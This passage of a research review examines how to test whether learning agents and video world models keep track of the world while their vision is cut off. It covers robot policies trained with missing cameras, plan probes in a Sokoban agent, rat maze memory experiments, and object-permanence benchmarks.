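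Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, propose a much stricter standard. They consider agents that encode what they have observed as an internal code z and predict how it will change. Such a model is "faithful" if it meets two conditions:

- Predicting the next code from the current code and action gives the same result as letting the environment take a step and encoding what the agent then observes.
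- Two different states of the environment never have the same code.

The test for the first condition starts the model from a real observation, lets it predict H steps without further observations, and compares the result with the code the agent would have had if it could see. These H steps are in effect a dark interval inside the model. A score of 100% means perfect agreement.

The researchers tested three agents with built-in predictive networks on simple control tasks, and none that learned from images was faithful. On cart-pole, the agent TD-MPC2 scored only 29.6% after ten steps but still solved the task. Its performance dropped sharply when the researchers removed the parts that estimate reward and value and choose actions, and planned with the predictive network alone. Another agent, LeWM, scored 96.7% after ten steps but earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 for a version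 that received the exact state instead of images. LeWM's predictions were good over short periods, but swinging up the pole requires planning further ahead.

By this standard, Freeman and colleagues' networks are not faithful either. The standard seems too strict for deciding whether an agent has any world model, because an agent may need to predict only part of its environment. Reporting what the model predicts, how accurately and for how many steps is more informative. An agent that contains a predictive network, such as TD-MPC2, can also fail a dark test if its predictions drift too quickly to guide it.

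### Recent training with missing cameras

Since 2025, researchers have applied similar training to large robot policies, often with interruptions much longer than a flicker. Jiang and colleagues trained their policies for another 30,000 steps, drawing 40% of the examples from episodes with some or all of the cameras interrupted. In most of these episodes, the cameras stayed off once they failed. A flag marked each missing camera, and the network ignored its image.

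They also trained a comparison version of GR00T N1.5 for the same number of steps with all cameras on. The table shows the percentage of tasks each version solved with all cameras on, and the percentage of those successes it kept when all cameras went off partway through a task.

| Version of GR00T N1.5 | All cameras on | Off at 30% of the usual time | Off at 45% | Off at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
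| Original | 45.0 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 12.4 |
| Further training with cameras on, generated images in the dark | 53.2 | 7.9 | 19.1 | 27.9 |
| Further training with missing cameras, no generated images | 54.0 | 15.1 | 25.2 | 33.4 |
| Further training with missing cameras, generated images in the dark | 54.4 | 14.7 | 24.2 | 36.9 |

The generated images were simple extrapolations of the motion between the last two real frames, and they made little difference to the version trained with missing cameras. The two versions that used generated images had the same amount of further training on the same data, so comparing them isolates the benefit of training with missing cameras. That training raised the share of successes kept by 6.8, 5.1 and 9.0 percentage points at the three cut-off times. It isn't clear how much the generated images helped the version trained only with cameras on, because Jiang and colleagues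 did not test that version without the images.

The version without generated images shows that training in the dark can produce competent behaviour without a world model or even a memory of the scene. Its inputs are the current camera images, the robot's joint readings and the instruction. With all the cameras off, it has no record of what it saw earlier, so it is a policy that reacts to the position of its own arm. It still kept a third of its successes when vision went off late.

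The results for individual tasks fit this explanation. With missing-camera training and generated images, the robot opened the head of a stand mixer in all 34 scenes where it lost vision late, up from 31% for the original policy. Its success rate at moving an object from the sink to the counter stayed at 2%. The first task may only require the arm to complete a familiar movement, while the second depends on where the object is.

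When only the cameras with a wider view failed, Jiang and colleagues used a separate world model, trained to predict video, to generate the missing images. The model also predicted the view from the wrist camera, which still worked. If this prediction differed too much from the real wrist image, the system stopped using the generated images. This method resembles observational dropout, but it trains the network explicitly to predict and checks its accuracy. It raised the share of successes kept after an early camera failure from 40.5% to 50.4%, but made no clear difference after a late one.

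Training with longer gaps doesn't always help. Raghavan and Singh (2026), in *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?*, studied a simulated robot that tracks its position from its wheels and from occasional sightings of landmarks. They trained some recurrent networks with gaps of 32 to 58 steps between sightings, in addition to the usual 6 to 27. When several sensing problems occurred together, the added training reduced the robot's typical distance from its intended path from 1.72 m to 1.06 m for one network. The gains were inconsistent when missing landmarks were the only problem, and networks that corrected a wheel-only position estimate did not improve.

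The effect of missing input also depends on the task. In *MEMBOT* (Noronha and Liang, 2025), a robot-arm agent with memory received zeros in place of a random share of its readings, which were numbers rather than images. With half of the readings missing, its success rate fell from 95% to 9% at sliding a plate but rose slightly, from 54% to 62%, at closing a drawer.

Training with missing inputs need not make an agent worse when it can see. The two versions of GR00T that had further training solved 53.2% and 54.0% of tasks when no cameras were missing at test time. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) reports that agents whose world models trained with randomly masked inputs or features learned more slowly at first but reached similar or slightly higher final scores on six simulated tasks.

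### Ways to blank an image

The image that replaces the real one can change the result, sometimes by a large amount. An experimenter has four main options.

| Replacement | Advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | Easy to apply to any agent | May be unfamiliar, or look like a real dark surface |
| Last frame, frozen | Looks familiar | Gives outdated information and keeps the last view available |
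| Random noise | Contains no information about the scene | Usually unfamiliar, and may cause erratic actions |
| Explicit "no image" flag | Distinguishes missing vision from a dark scene | The agent must have learned what the flag means |

*Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of black and frozen camera images on π0.5 and GR00T policies. Each robot had one camera on its wrist and one that viewed the whole scene, and only one camera failed at a time. With the scene camera black from the start, π0.5 succeeded in 28.9% of episodes and GR00T in 51.6%. With the same camera frozen, success rates were between 5.8% and 9.3%.

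Freezing the image was less disruptive at first than blacking it out. For the first 20 steps after the wrist camera froze, the robots moved almost exactly as they would with a working camera. By steps 50 to 79, their movements bore almost no relation to the normal ones. Freezing the scene camera also made π0.5 exceed a joint's speed limit in 85.3% of episodes in one set of tests, which never happened with a black image. A policy that keeps receiving an old image may repeatedly try to correct an error it has already corrected.

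A frozen image is a poor choice for a lights-out test because the agent doesn't need to remember what it last saw. If the frozen image shows a sign marking the correct branch at a junction, the sign stays in view throughout the dark interval, and a reactive policy can still respond to it. Freezing is more useful as a separate test of whether an agent can detect that its camera has stopped working.

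Noise avoids this leak if the experimenter draws it anew at every step. A reactive policy's actions are then still independent draws from a single distribution, so the 4.9% limit for the eight-action corridor still applies. The only difference is that even a deterministic policy will now vary its actions and may occasionally succeed by luck.

For an agent that is already trained, it is best to try replacing the image with black, plain grey and noise in separate tests. If the agent succeeds with grey but fails with black, the black image itself is probably the problem. For an agent that will train with dark intervals, an explicit flag that vision is off is better, ideally with the image left out of the network's calculations, as in Jiang and colleagues' method.

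Some agents have had practice with missing images even if nobody trained them in the dark. Many use a vision network that someone else trained earlier, and that training may have involved filling in hidden parts of a video, as it did for V-JEPA 2.1. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026), V-JEPA 2.1 was the most robust of four video networks when the researchers covered part of the picture with a grey square, froze some frames or set random patches to zero. An experimenter should check how the vision network was trained before describing an agent as new to missing images.

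### Testing agents with and without training in the dark

Where possible, the experimenter should train two copies of the same agent for the same number of steps, one with dark intervals and one without, and test both in the light and in the dark. The number of steps should match because extra training can improve results by itself. GR00T's success with all cameras on rose from 45.0% to 53.2% after further training with no cameras missing. Training several copies of each is better still, since results can vary between runs.

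| Result in the dark: trained in the light only | Result in the dark: trained with dark intervals | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The agent did not need practice in the dark |
| Fails | Succeeds | The agent learned the ability from dark intervals, or had it already but could not handle the unfamiliar image |
| Fails | Fails | The task is too hard for this design without vision, or the training was unsuitable |
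| Succeeds | Fails | Training with dark intervals probably disrupted the agent's learning |

If only the agent trained with dark intervals succeeds, a third copy can help separate the two explanations. Its training should include black images only when it has no decision to make, such as on straight corridors or while the experimenter holds it still. It can then get used to the black image without practising turns or choices in the dark. If it succeeds at dark junctions, the agent trained only in the light probably failed because the black image was unfamiliar. If it fails, practice at making decisions in the dark was probably important, although it may also have failed because it learned to go straight or stand still whenever the image is black.

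Dark intervals in training should also be shorter than those in the test. The Delft agents, for example, sometimes crossed blind stretches at least four times as long as any in their training. Longer test intervals rule out a response learned for one exact length, but a simple rule can still work over intervals longer than those in training.

A report of the results should give the share of training time spent in the dark, the distribution of interval lengths, and the image or flag that replaced the agent's vision. The interval lengths matter because an agent that is blind half the time may have trained with blackouts of two steps or of 50, and only the longer ones would have given it much practice at finding its way without sight.

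## Testing whether a plan existed before the lights went out

An agent that looks at a maze and then crosses it in the dark may have planned its whole route beforehand, or it may have kept track of its position and chosen each move as it went. If nothing unexpected happens in the dark, both kinds of agent can make exactly the same moves. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to disturb the agent or examine its internal state.

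### A maze that separates them

Suppose an agent moves one square at a time on a grid. It sees food four squares to the north, with a wall in between. Going round the west end of the wall takes ten moves (three west, four north and three east), and going round the east end takes twelve (four east, four north and four west). The lights go off, and the agent heads west.

The agent could be following a stored list of ten moves. It could have a stored route, "round the west end", and use its sense of position to stay on it. Or it could have decided nothing in advance and work out at every step which way is shorter from its current position. The table shows what each kind of agent does if something happens after its first move.

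| Agent | The next move fails, and the agent senses this | The experimenter moves the agent three squares east, and it senses this | The experimenter moves the agent three squares east, and it senses nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored list of moves | Turns north too early and hits the wall | Turns north too early and hits the wall | Turns north too early and hits the wall |
| Stored route | Repeats the move and reaches the food | Goes back round the west end, in 12 more moves | Turns north too early and hits the wall |
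| Fresh choice at each step | Repeats the move and reaches the food | Goes round the east end, in 10 more moves | Turns north too early and hits the wall |

Moving the agent without its sensing the move doesn't show whether it is following a stored list of movements, following a stored route, or choosing its movements as it goes. Making a movement fail identifies the agent with a stored list, but the other two correct the error in the same way. Only a move that the agent can sense, to a place from which the other route is shorter, distinguishes all three. In the Animal-AI arena, the kind of program that forces an agent's first choices in a radial maze could also steer it to the new place.

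If the agent goes back round the west end, it has probably committed to a route. But it might just prefer going west, so the experimenter should check that it goes east when it starts from the new square, in the light and in the dark. Mirroring the maze in half the runs also helps.

If the agent goes east, it may have had no plan, or it may have dropped its plan and made a new one. An agent that chooses afresh may also be an excellent planner. The game-playing system MuZero, for example, searches through the consequences of many options before each move. This maze therefore tests whether an agent commits to a plan, not whether it can make one.

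### Do rats remember where they have yet to go?

Psychologists have asked whether a rat that has emptied some arms of a radial-arm maze remembers where it has been (retrospective memory) or where it still has to go (prospective memory), which is closer to having a plan.

Cook, Brown and Riley (1985), in *Flexible Memory Processing by Rats*, tested whether rats in a 12-arm maze remember the arms they have visited (retrospective memory) or the arms they have yet to visit (prospective memory). They took each rat out for 15 minutes after its 2nd, 4th, 6th, 8th or 10th choice, then let it finish. They assumed that a delay hurts performance more when the rat has more to remember. After k choices, a rat must remember k arms if it uses retrospective memory and 12 − k if it uses prospective memory, so later delays should hurt performance more in the first case and less in the second. A rat that uses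 whichever list is shorter would have to remember 2, 4, 6, 4 and 2 arms at the five points, so a delay in the middle should hurt most.

A rat has more opportunities to return to an old arm after ten choices than after two, so the researchers corrected for this. They measured the damage as

(Vₑ / Oₑ) − (V꜀ / O꜀),

where V is the number of returns to arms visited before the delay and O is the number of such arms. The first fraction comes from trials with a delay, and the second from the same point in trials without one.

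In the first experiment, with nine well-trained rats, delays in the middle of the trial hurt performance most (p < 0.02 for the curve). Rats that follow a fixed order of arms might find it harder to resume in the middle, so in a later experiment with 21 new rats the researchers chose the arms before the delay at random. The curve remained (p < 0.05). They then tested these rats with a choice between one visited and one unvisited arm, so that guessing would produce errors 50% of the time at every point. The rats again made the most errors after delays in the middle (p < 0.002), although the pattern vanished in the second half of that experiment, when they made very few errors.

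The order of the errors also supported a switch. If a rat remembers which arms it has visited, it should forget the oldest visits first. After four or six choices, the rats tended to return to the arms they had visited earliest. After eight or ten, they showed almost no such tendency, as expected if they were remembering the arms they had not yet visited.

The switch was less clear with a one-hour delay. Rats interrupted after ten choices mostly returned to arms they had visited early in the trial, which suggests retrospective memory. If they had been using prospective memory with the 15-minute delay, they must still have had information about the visited arms.

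### Caution as a rival explanation

Late in a trial most arms are empty, so a rat has good reason to be choosier. Brown, Wheeler and Riley (1989), in *Evidence for a shift in the choice criterion of rats*, argued that this could explain the 1985 results without any prospective memory. Suppose a rat considers one of two arms at random. It accepts an unvisited arm with probability N and a visited one with probability F, and if it rejects the arm it picks one of the two at random again. Its chance of ending up in the unvisited arm is

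N / (N + F).

With N = 0.9 and F = 0.3, the rat is right 75% of the time. If it becomes both more forgetful and more cautious, so that N = 0.6 and F = 0.12, it is right 83% of the time. Its ability to tell the arms apart, on the standard measure d′, falls from 1.81 to 1.43, but it makes fewer mistakes because it rejects more arms before settling on one.

To separate memory from caution, Brown and colleagues gave 17 rats a different choice after the delay. Each rat could enter a single open arm, which held food if the rat had not yet visited it, or press a food cup in the centre, which provided food if it had. Rats pressed the cup relatively more often after late delays (p < 0.01), so they did become more cautious. If they had switched to prospective memory, they should have been worst at distinguishing visited from unvisited arms after delays in the middle, but they were not. If anything,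 this ability declined steadily as the delay came later, though the trend was not statistically significant.

This weakens the 1985 conclusion but doesn't overturn it. When the researchers put their measured acceptance rates into the formula, it predicted nearly flat accuracy for the first test of each session, between 78.0% and 79.7% at all five points, whereas the 1985 results had a clear dip. Caution also doesn't explain the order of the errors, and Brown and colleagues called their own work preliminary.

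Experiments with pigeons give another reason for doubt. Zentall (2010), in *Coding of stimuli by animals*, describes a version of the task with five keys, each of which gives food once per trial. As with the rats, a delay in the middle of the trial reduced accuracy the most. In a later version, with a choice between two keys after the delay, the pigeons made fewer errors the later the delay came, which looked like prospective memory throughout. But a pigeon with a favourite key will usually peck it first, and if the delay comes early, that key is more likely to reappear as the wrong answer. Gipson, DiGian and colleagues (2008), in *Radial Maze Analog for Pigeons*, removed this problem by making the pigeons peck the keys in a random order. The delay then reduced accuracy by about the same amount wherever it came.

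Cook and colleagues had already combined a random order with a two-arm choice, so a preference for certain arms can't explain their result in the same way. The pigeons may also have changed their strategy when they no longer chose the order. Whether rats use prospective memory in the radial-arm maze is still uncertain.

Brown later studied whether rats use a map to decide which arm to approach. According to Brown and Moore, rats in an ordinary maze seem to look at arms one at a time and accept or reject each. The arms they turned towards were no more likely than chance to contain food, so there was no sign that a map guided them. But when the maze hid the surrounding room, rats did move towards arms that still held food. Cues inside the maze, such as smell, could explain part of this, but Brown's group argued that the rats also needed a map of the arms. Rats may therefore use a map mainly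 when they can't see the room around them, so an agent that shows no planning in the light could still plan in the dark.

Even firm evidence of prospective memory would not show that a rat had a full plan, because it could remember that arms 3, 7 and 10 still have food without having decided on an order. The method also works poorly on artificial agents, because a recurrent network with hundreds of units may store ten arms as easily as two. A dark interval in the middle of the search would then harm its performance no more than one at another time, whether the network stored the arms it had visited or the arms that remained.

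### Future positions in ForageWorld

With an artificial agent, researchers can look for a plan directly. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents in ForageWorld, a simulated 96 × 96 grid where agents must find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. An agent sees only the 9 × 11 squares around it, and the layout is new in every episode. The agents learned through PPO and had a recurrent layer of 512 units, but no component designed to predict how the environment would change.

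The researchers recorded the state of the recurrent layer at each step, then fitted a linear formula to estimate from that state how far, and in which direction, the agent would move over a given number of future steps. They fitted the formula on the first 75% of each episode and tested it on the rest. It beat a baseline built from the agent's average movement for up to 50–100 steps into the future, and for the same range into the past.

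This is weaker evidence of planning than it seems. An agent near the eastern edge of the grid will probably be further west in 50 steps, even if it has no plan. The agents were also asleep about a quarter of the time, and a sleeping agent won't go anywhere soon. The average-movement baseline doesn't account for either of these effects. A better comparison would be a formula that uses only the agent's current position, direction, hunger and tiredness. If the recurrent layer still gave better predictions, a plan would be a more plausible explanation.

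The researchers had also trained the agents to report their position relative to their starting point. Without this extra objective, the formula did no better than the baseline, and the agents performed worse in large arenas. The agents did not learn to encode their position just from learning to survive.

The agents' behaviour shows memory. About 50 steps before they ate, they tended to choose food patches that they had visited recently, where they had seen more cows (the food in ForageWorld) and met fewer predators. But an agent could do this without a plan, by weighing up these factors afresh at each step. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, an article with the same title as the paper, acknowledge that it is very difficult to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent has an internal plan. They also describe planning in ForageWorld as helpful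 rather than necessary.

The researchers removed whole parts of the design, such as the recurrent layer, but did not alter the predicted position inside a working agent to see whether the agent would go somewhere else.

### Plans that researchers could change

Bush and colleagues carried out that kind of intervention on their Sokoban agent, which must push four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 board. The agent's network has three recurrent layers, each arranged like the board, with 32 numbers per square.

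The researchers trained probes, which are small models that read a chosen quantity from a network's internal state. One probe predicted whether the agent would step onto a given square at any point in the rest of the episode, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off that square in the same period, and which way. These probes were far more accurate than probes that received only the board, so the network had already worked out much of what it would do.

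The predicted moves usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Sometimes the agent first formed an obvious route that would not work, then replaced it with a longer one that did. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, giving its network 15 extra rounds of computation, the plan decoded with the probes matched the agent's later actions more and more closely.

To test whether these plans affected the agent's behavior, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They altered the numbers for certain squares so that the network represented the short route as one it would never take and the long route as its next move. The table shows how often the agent solved levels by the long route, out of 200 of each type. As a control, the researchers made random alterations of similar size.

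| What the researchers altered | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Control for the agent's path | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's path | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Control for a box's path | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the plans guide the agent. The control results varied widely between sets of random alterations, but the gap is large, especially in the third layer.

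The experiment doesn't show that the agent could settle on a plan and then follow it without looking, because the agent saw the whole board at every step and could have rebuilt its plan each time. The researchers also repeated the "never" alteration along the short route at every step, which would keep suppressing that route even if the agent replanned. Making the alteration only once, just as the agent's vision is switched off, would be a better test of a stored plan.

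### What competence at many goals implies

A theorem by Richens and colleagues provides another way to argue that an agent contains a predictive model, based on the agent's success at many multi-step goals. It doesn't require disturbing the agent or looking inside it. The theorem assumes that the agent has a full view of the state, that the environment has a finite number of states and unchanging rules, and that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other.

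The proof offers the agent bets about its environment. Suppose a door opens with an unknown probability P each time the agent pushes it. The agent can aim for the door to open either at most k times in 20 pushes or more than k times. Its first action shows which outcome it has chosen.

If P is 0.7, a perfect agent chooses "more than k" for every k up to 13 and "at most k" from 14 upwards. Someone who knows nothing about the door can see where the agent switches and estimate P as 14/20 = 0.7. Repeating this for every state and action produces a model of the whole environment. An imperfect agent may switch in slightly the wrong place, so the theorem allows for an error in each estimate.

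The behaviour of a short-sighted agent, which pursues only goals it can reach in one step, reveals much less about any world model it has. Suppose it wants the door open now and can push or pull. It will push if pushing works 90% of the time and pulling 20%, but also if the figures are 60% and 50%. Its choice shows which action is better but not how likely either is to work. The theorem doesn't establish whether such an agent has a detailed model.

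Zhu notes that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world, and the theorem makes one version of that idea precise. But two agents could contain the same model even if one chose its route before its vision was switched off and the other chose each move while unable to see.

A lights-out test can at least use varied goals, which the theorem emphasises. In an eight-arm maze, an experimenter could ask the agent to visit three different arms in a given order, such as 3, 6 and then 1. There are 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 such goals. If the agent trains on some of them and succeeds in the dark on the rest, memorising a separate sequence for each goal can't plausibly explain its success.

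### Manipulations that test for a plan

The three-arm task also lets the experimenter control when the agent could have made a plan. The agent can learn its goal from a signal that doesn't depend on vision, such as three numbers. In half the runs, the signal arrives shortly before the lights go off, and in the other half shortly afterwards. The experimenter holds the agent still until it has the signal and the lights are off, so it always starts from the same place.

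If the agent does equally well in both cases, it didn't need to choose its route while the lights were on. It is unlikely to have prepared a route for each of the 336 possible goals. If it does worse when the signal comes late, it probably uses the lit period to plan. The experimenter should first check that the agent can use a late signal to reach a single arm, because trouble reading the signal in the dark may also explain the worse performance.

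Another test varies how long the agent waits in the dark before it can move. Once the agent has its goal, it receives no new information while it waits, so any improvement must come from its own computation. Waiting should help most in mazes where the most obvious route is a dead end. If it helps just as much in simple corridors, the agent may only need time to recover from the sudden change in its image. An improvement from waiting would show that the agent's plan was unfinished when the lights went off. If waiting makes no difference, the agent may have already finished its plan, or it may never plan at all.

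The two-route maze also tests commitment, but only if the agent can sense being moved. Together, these manipulations can support the conclusion that the agent probably had a plan, but an agent that replans quickly may still look like one that never planned.

The most direct test is to find the plan in the agent's network at the last lit step and alter it once, so that it leads round the other end of the wall. Both ends should be open and the two routes equally long, so that an agent choosing a route afresh has no reason to prefer the altered one. If the agent then follows the altered route in the dark, and equally large random alterations don't make it do so, it was carrying out a plan that existed before the lights went out.

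## Changing the world while the agent cannot see

In a maze where nothing else moves, an agent that cannot see needs to update only its own position. If the food was behind the left-hand wall when vision went off, it is still there 50 steps later, so remembering the maze works as well as predicting it. Success in a static maze is therefore mainly evidence of memory and path integration.

A moving object makes the stored picture out of date. Suppose that some food is rolling to the right at v units per step when the lights go off, and that it slows by d at every step. After t steps it has rolled about

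vt − dt²/2

units, and it stops after v²/(2d). With d = 0.01, food rolling at 0.3 units per step stops 4.5 units away, and food rolling at 0.5 stops 12.5 units away. Now put one wall in front of the stretch from 3 to 6 units and another in front of the stretch from 11 to 14. An agent that goes to where it last saw the food finds nothing. An agent that remembers only the direction knows to search on the right, but not behind which wall. To pick the correct wall straight away, it needs the food's speed and some idea of how rolling objects slow down.

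An agent can easily memorise two speeds and two walls as a pair of habits, so the test should include speeds that it did not meet in training. Even then, the agent might use the last lit frames to predict the stopping place before the dark interval, then remember it as a fixed spot. In a stricter version, the lights return at an unpredictable moment while the food is still rolling behind a long wall, and the agent must intercept it. The agent then needs an estimate of where the food is at whatever moment the lights return.

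### Rolling food in the Animal-AI arena

*Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Voudouris, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a simpler task of this kind, based on an experiment with chicks. Object permanence is the understanding that objects still exist when they are out of sight. The environment freezes the agent while food rolls from the centre of the arena towards one side. In the blackout version, the lights go off while the food is still equally far from both sides, and it rolls behind a wall in the dark. The lights then come back on, and the agent has to fetch the food.

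The last lit frame alone doesn't show which way the food was rolling, so the agent needs at least two frames to predict where the food will go. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) describes a video test based on the same principle, in which no single frame shows which cup hides the ball or which cups are changing places. However, the cups remain in view, so a model can follow them without predicting any unseen movement. *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (2026) studies how a model can learn to track them this way.

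Some layouts of the rolling-food task have only one wall tall enough to hide the food. If the agent can't see the food when the lights return, it can infer that the food is behind that wall, even if it ignored which way the food rolled. An agent that always goes behind the largest wall would also do well, without understanding hidden objects at all.

The researchers therefore added two tasks in which that habit doesn't help. In the cup task, food drops into one of three walled areas, and the agent must choose a ramp that lets it in but not out again. In the grid task, food drops into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes. An agent could solve both by going to where it last saw the food, but this fails after a blackout, so neither habit is enough to pass all three tasks. Each task also had control versions, with transparent or missing walls, or with holes too shallow to hide the food.

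### Scores of children and learned agents

The researchers tested 30 children aged 4 to 7, who played up to 38 tasks with hidden food. They also trained five copies each of PPO and Dreamer-v3 on different sets of tasks, and ran them on about 4,200 tasks, 1,830 of which had hidden food. A rule-following agent approached any food it could see and walked round obstacles, but had no memory of objects. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the children and some of the agents passed.

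| Player | Basic tasks | Cups: visible / hidden | Holes: visible / hidden | Rolling food: visible / hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 34.4 | 12.5 / 6.7 | 8.7 / 3.3 | 7.2 / 3.1 |
| PPO 1 | 75.2 | 5.4 / 0.0 | 28.3 / 0.0 | 11.6 / 0.0 |
| Dreamer 3 | 18.3 | 1.2 / 0.0 | 70.4 / 5.7 | 40.6 / 21.4 |
| Dreamer 4 | 11.0 | 6.5 / 7.0 | 20.8 / 5.7 | 26.6 / 25.4 |
| Rule-following agent | 98.5 | 41.8 / 11.5 | 58.0 / 3.9 | 68.4 / 48.6 |
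| Children | 98.6 | 47.2 / 60.8 | 70.8 / 69.2 | 70.8 / 68.2 |

The rule-following agent passed almost half of the hidden rolling-food tasks, nearly twice as many as the best learned agent. It can't remember the food, so it probably walked round the walls until it found the food again. A pass on this task is therefore weak evidence of object permanence. The hidden-food scores also combine blackout trials with trials in which the food rolled behind a wall in full view, so they don't show how well anyone coped with the blackouts.

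Dreamer 3's results on the holes are the clearest failure. It did as well as the children when the food stayed visible, but passed only 5.7% of the tasks when the food was out of sight. Practice could explain part of this gap, because Dreamer 3 had trained on the visible versions but not the hidden ones.

Most of the other low scores are harder to interpret. PPO 1 passed none of the hidden tasks, but it also failed nearly all the cup and rolling-food tasks when the food was visible. Dreamer 4 did almost equally well on rolling food whether or not it was hidden, but this may not reflect object permanence, because its training had included a sample of the hidden tasks and it did worse than random actions on the basic ones. Voudouris, Liu and colleagues concluded that only the children showed robust object permanence. That is fair, but for most of the agents the lack of evidence does not show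 that the ability was absent.

The controls improve on the 2022 comparison of children with competition agents, which gave the children only four object-permanence tasks and had no explicit controls. The new tasks come from O-PIAAGETS, a 2022 collection of over 13,000 task variants. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) used that collection to check a method of measuring abilities by applying it to artificial agents with known strengths and weaknesses. "Achilles heel" agents had object permanence but were poor at something else, while "fraudster" agents lacked it but behaved as if they had it. Running both kinds of agent through a new lights-out test would show whether its scoring can distinguish them.

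### Video models that look away

A video world model generates what a camera would see, often in response to instructions about where the camera should point. Researchers can turn the camera away from something that is changing and then turn it back.

*Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) introduces StEvo-Bench, the closest match to a lights-out test. It covers 225 processes, such as water pouring into a glass. The researchers instruct a model to generate a video in which the process starts and the view is then interrupted by switching off the lights, blocking the camera or turning it away. They discard any video in which the process didn't begin or the view wasn't blocked. In the remaining videos, they check whether the process advanced, whether it obeyed physics, and whether the rest of the scene stayed the same.

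The video generators Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro advanced the process in 84.6% of cases on average in full view, but in 17.4% when the view was interrupted. In one example, an air mattress with an open valve stopped deflating when the lights went off. The models could therefore generate many of these changes, but usually didn't when they were out of sight. No model with direct camera control advanced the process in more than 3.4% of cases.

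A memory of past frames did not help. VMem, a model with a memory module, could reproduce its first frame quite accurately after looking away, but the process in the scene had not advanced. Ma and colleagues tested VMem only on examples and did not score it. The result still illustrates the difference between remembering a scene and predicting it, because a model that remembers the old frame better is more likely to show the scene unchanged.

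*Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026) introduces a similar benchmark, WRBench. According to *Persistent Computational State* (2026), WRBench covers 23 models and 9,600 videos, and the models typically fail in the same way, by freezing the world when observation stops. *MemoBench* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the same thing with 360 cases in which objects leave the view and should come back changed.

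Another AI model usually scores this kind of test by watching the video. *World Observer* (2026) objects that such a judge can tell only whether an object's return looks natural, not whether the object is in the right place. A ball that reappears two metres from where it should have rolled may still look natural. In StEvo-Bench, the automatic judge agreed with human raters 79.5% of the time on whether a process had advanced, slightly more often than the raters agreed with one another. Large differences such as 84.6% against 17.4% should be reliable despite that much disagreement, but small differences between models may not be. An Animal-AI experiment avoids the problem because the simulator records where the food is.

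### A moving ball and a stationary one

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, separated memory from prediction more directly. They studied V-JEPA 2, which predicts a compressed description of the missing parts of a video instead of generating pixels. They made pairs of videos that were identical except in one hidden strip, where a ball was either present or absent. They checked whether the model's prediction for the strip was closer to the version with the ball or the one without it.

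Just after a moving ball disappeared, the prediction from one version of the model was closer to the world with the ball than to the world without it in 92% of 60 scenes. About 0.27 seconds later, this was true in none of them. When the ball had stopped before it was hidden, the prediction was closer to the world with the ball in 41% of scenes on average from about half a second onwards. Copying the last visible frame would have given 97–98%.

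Extra training on natural video, with parts of the picture blanked out from some moment to the end, improved the model's memory of a moving ball more than its prediction of the ball's movement. The model kept the ball in its predictions for 1.1 seconds, but mostly in the wrong place. In 77% of scenes, the prediction at 0.8 seconds best matched a ball that had stopped where it was last visible. It best matched a ball that had continued moving in only 18%.

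The result also depends on how the model is tested, so a model can fail one hidden-object test and do better on another without changing internally. When the researchers also hid a random 90% of the remaining picture, as in the model's original training, the same version kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds without extra training. When most of the picture was visible, the model may have filled in the gap from the surrounding area instead of using the past.

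### Forgotten changes and changes that never happened

If a video should end with a marble in an open tin but ends with the tin closed, the model may have forgotten the marble, or it may have remembered the marble but failed to open the tin. *Execution Before Memory* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called MIST to separate these explanations. Each of its 43 cases has three five-second shots. The first sets up the scene, the second hides the container and the third should show what is inside. The researchers separately score the setup, whether the answer is visible too early, whether the container opens and what it contains.

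The video generator Wan TI2V-5B usually set up the scene correctly and never revealed the answer early, but the container stayed closed in 41 of the 43 final shots. In 38 of those 41, a hand appeared but didn't open it. A single memory score would have counted all 41 as forgetting, although none of them tested the model's memory.

Rewriting the instructions for the final shot helped mainly when the new instructions named the container's contents. With the contents named, and the best of five attempts kept for each case, 29 videos were fully correct and 5 containers stayed closed. Those 29 successes are not evidence of memory, because the model could have read the contents in the instructions. When the instructions did not name the contents, 28 containers stayed closed, and only 2 of the other 15 videos were correct. That hints at a real problem with memory, but 15 videos are too few to say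 much, and a container can also have the wrong contents because the model never put the right object in.

The same difficulty affects the larger benchmarks. In 40 WRBench cases, only 18 of another Wan model's videos passed the check that the camera had returned to the scene. On a separate benchmark called MBench-T, the camera usually did return, but objects often hadn't changed as they should have while out of view. For example, a piece of candy that should have been broken was still whole. Jin and colleagues treat this as a failure to carry out the change. One would also expect it from a model that remembers the old scene and doesn't update it, and one can't tell the two apart from the final frame.

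*SceneMemBench* (Si, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different confound. A model that generates a whole journey through a scene may take a wrong turn or gradually lose picture quality before its memory is tested. In each of 600 test cases, the researchers therefore gave every model the same true recording of the journey so far and asked it to generate only the short return. In another 60 cases, each model generated the whole journey itself. Models' strengths and weaknesses could look quite different in the two settings.

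They also distinguished between returning to a view the model had already received and seeing the same place from a new position, which was generally harder. The new position better tests whether the model knows the layout, because the model can't succeed by replaying an old frame. But nothing in these scenes moves on its own, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can predict hidden changes.

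In a lights-out test, a simple equivalent of the shared recording is to have a program steer every agent along the same route until the lights go off, so that all of them have received the same images. Forced visits in a radial-arm maze work similarly.

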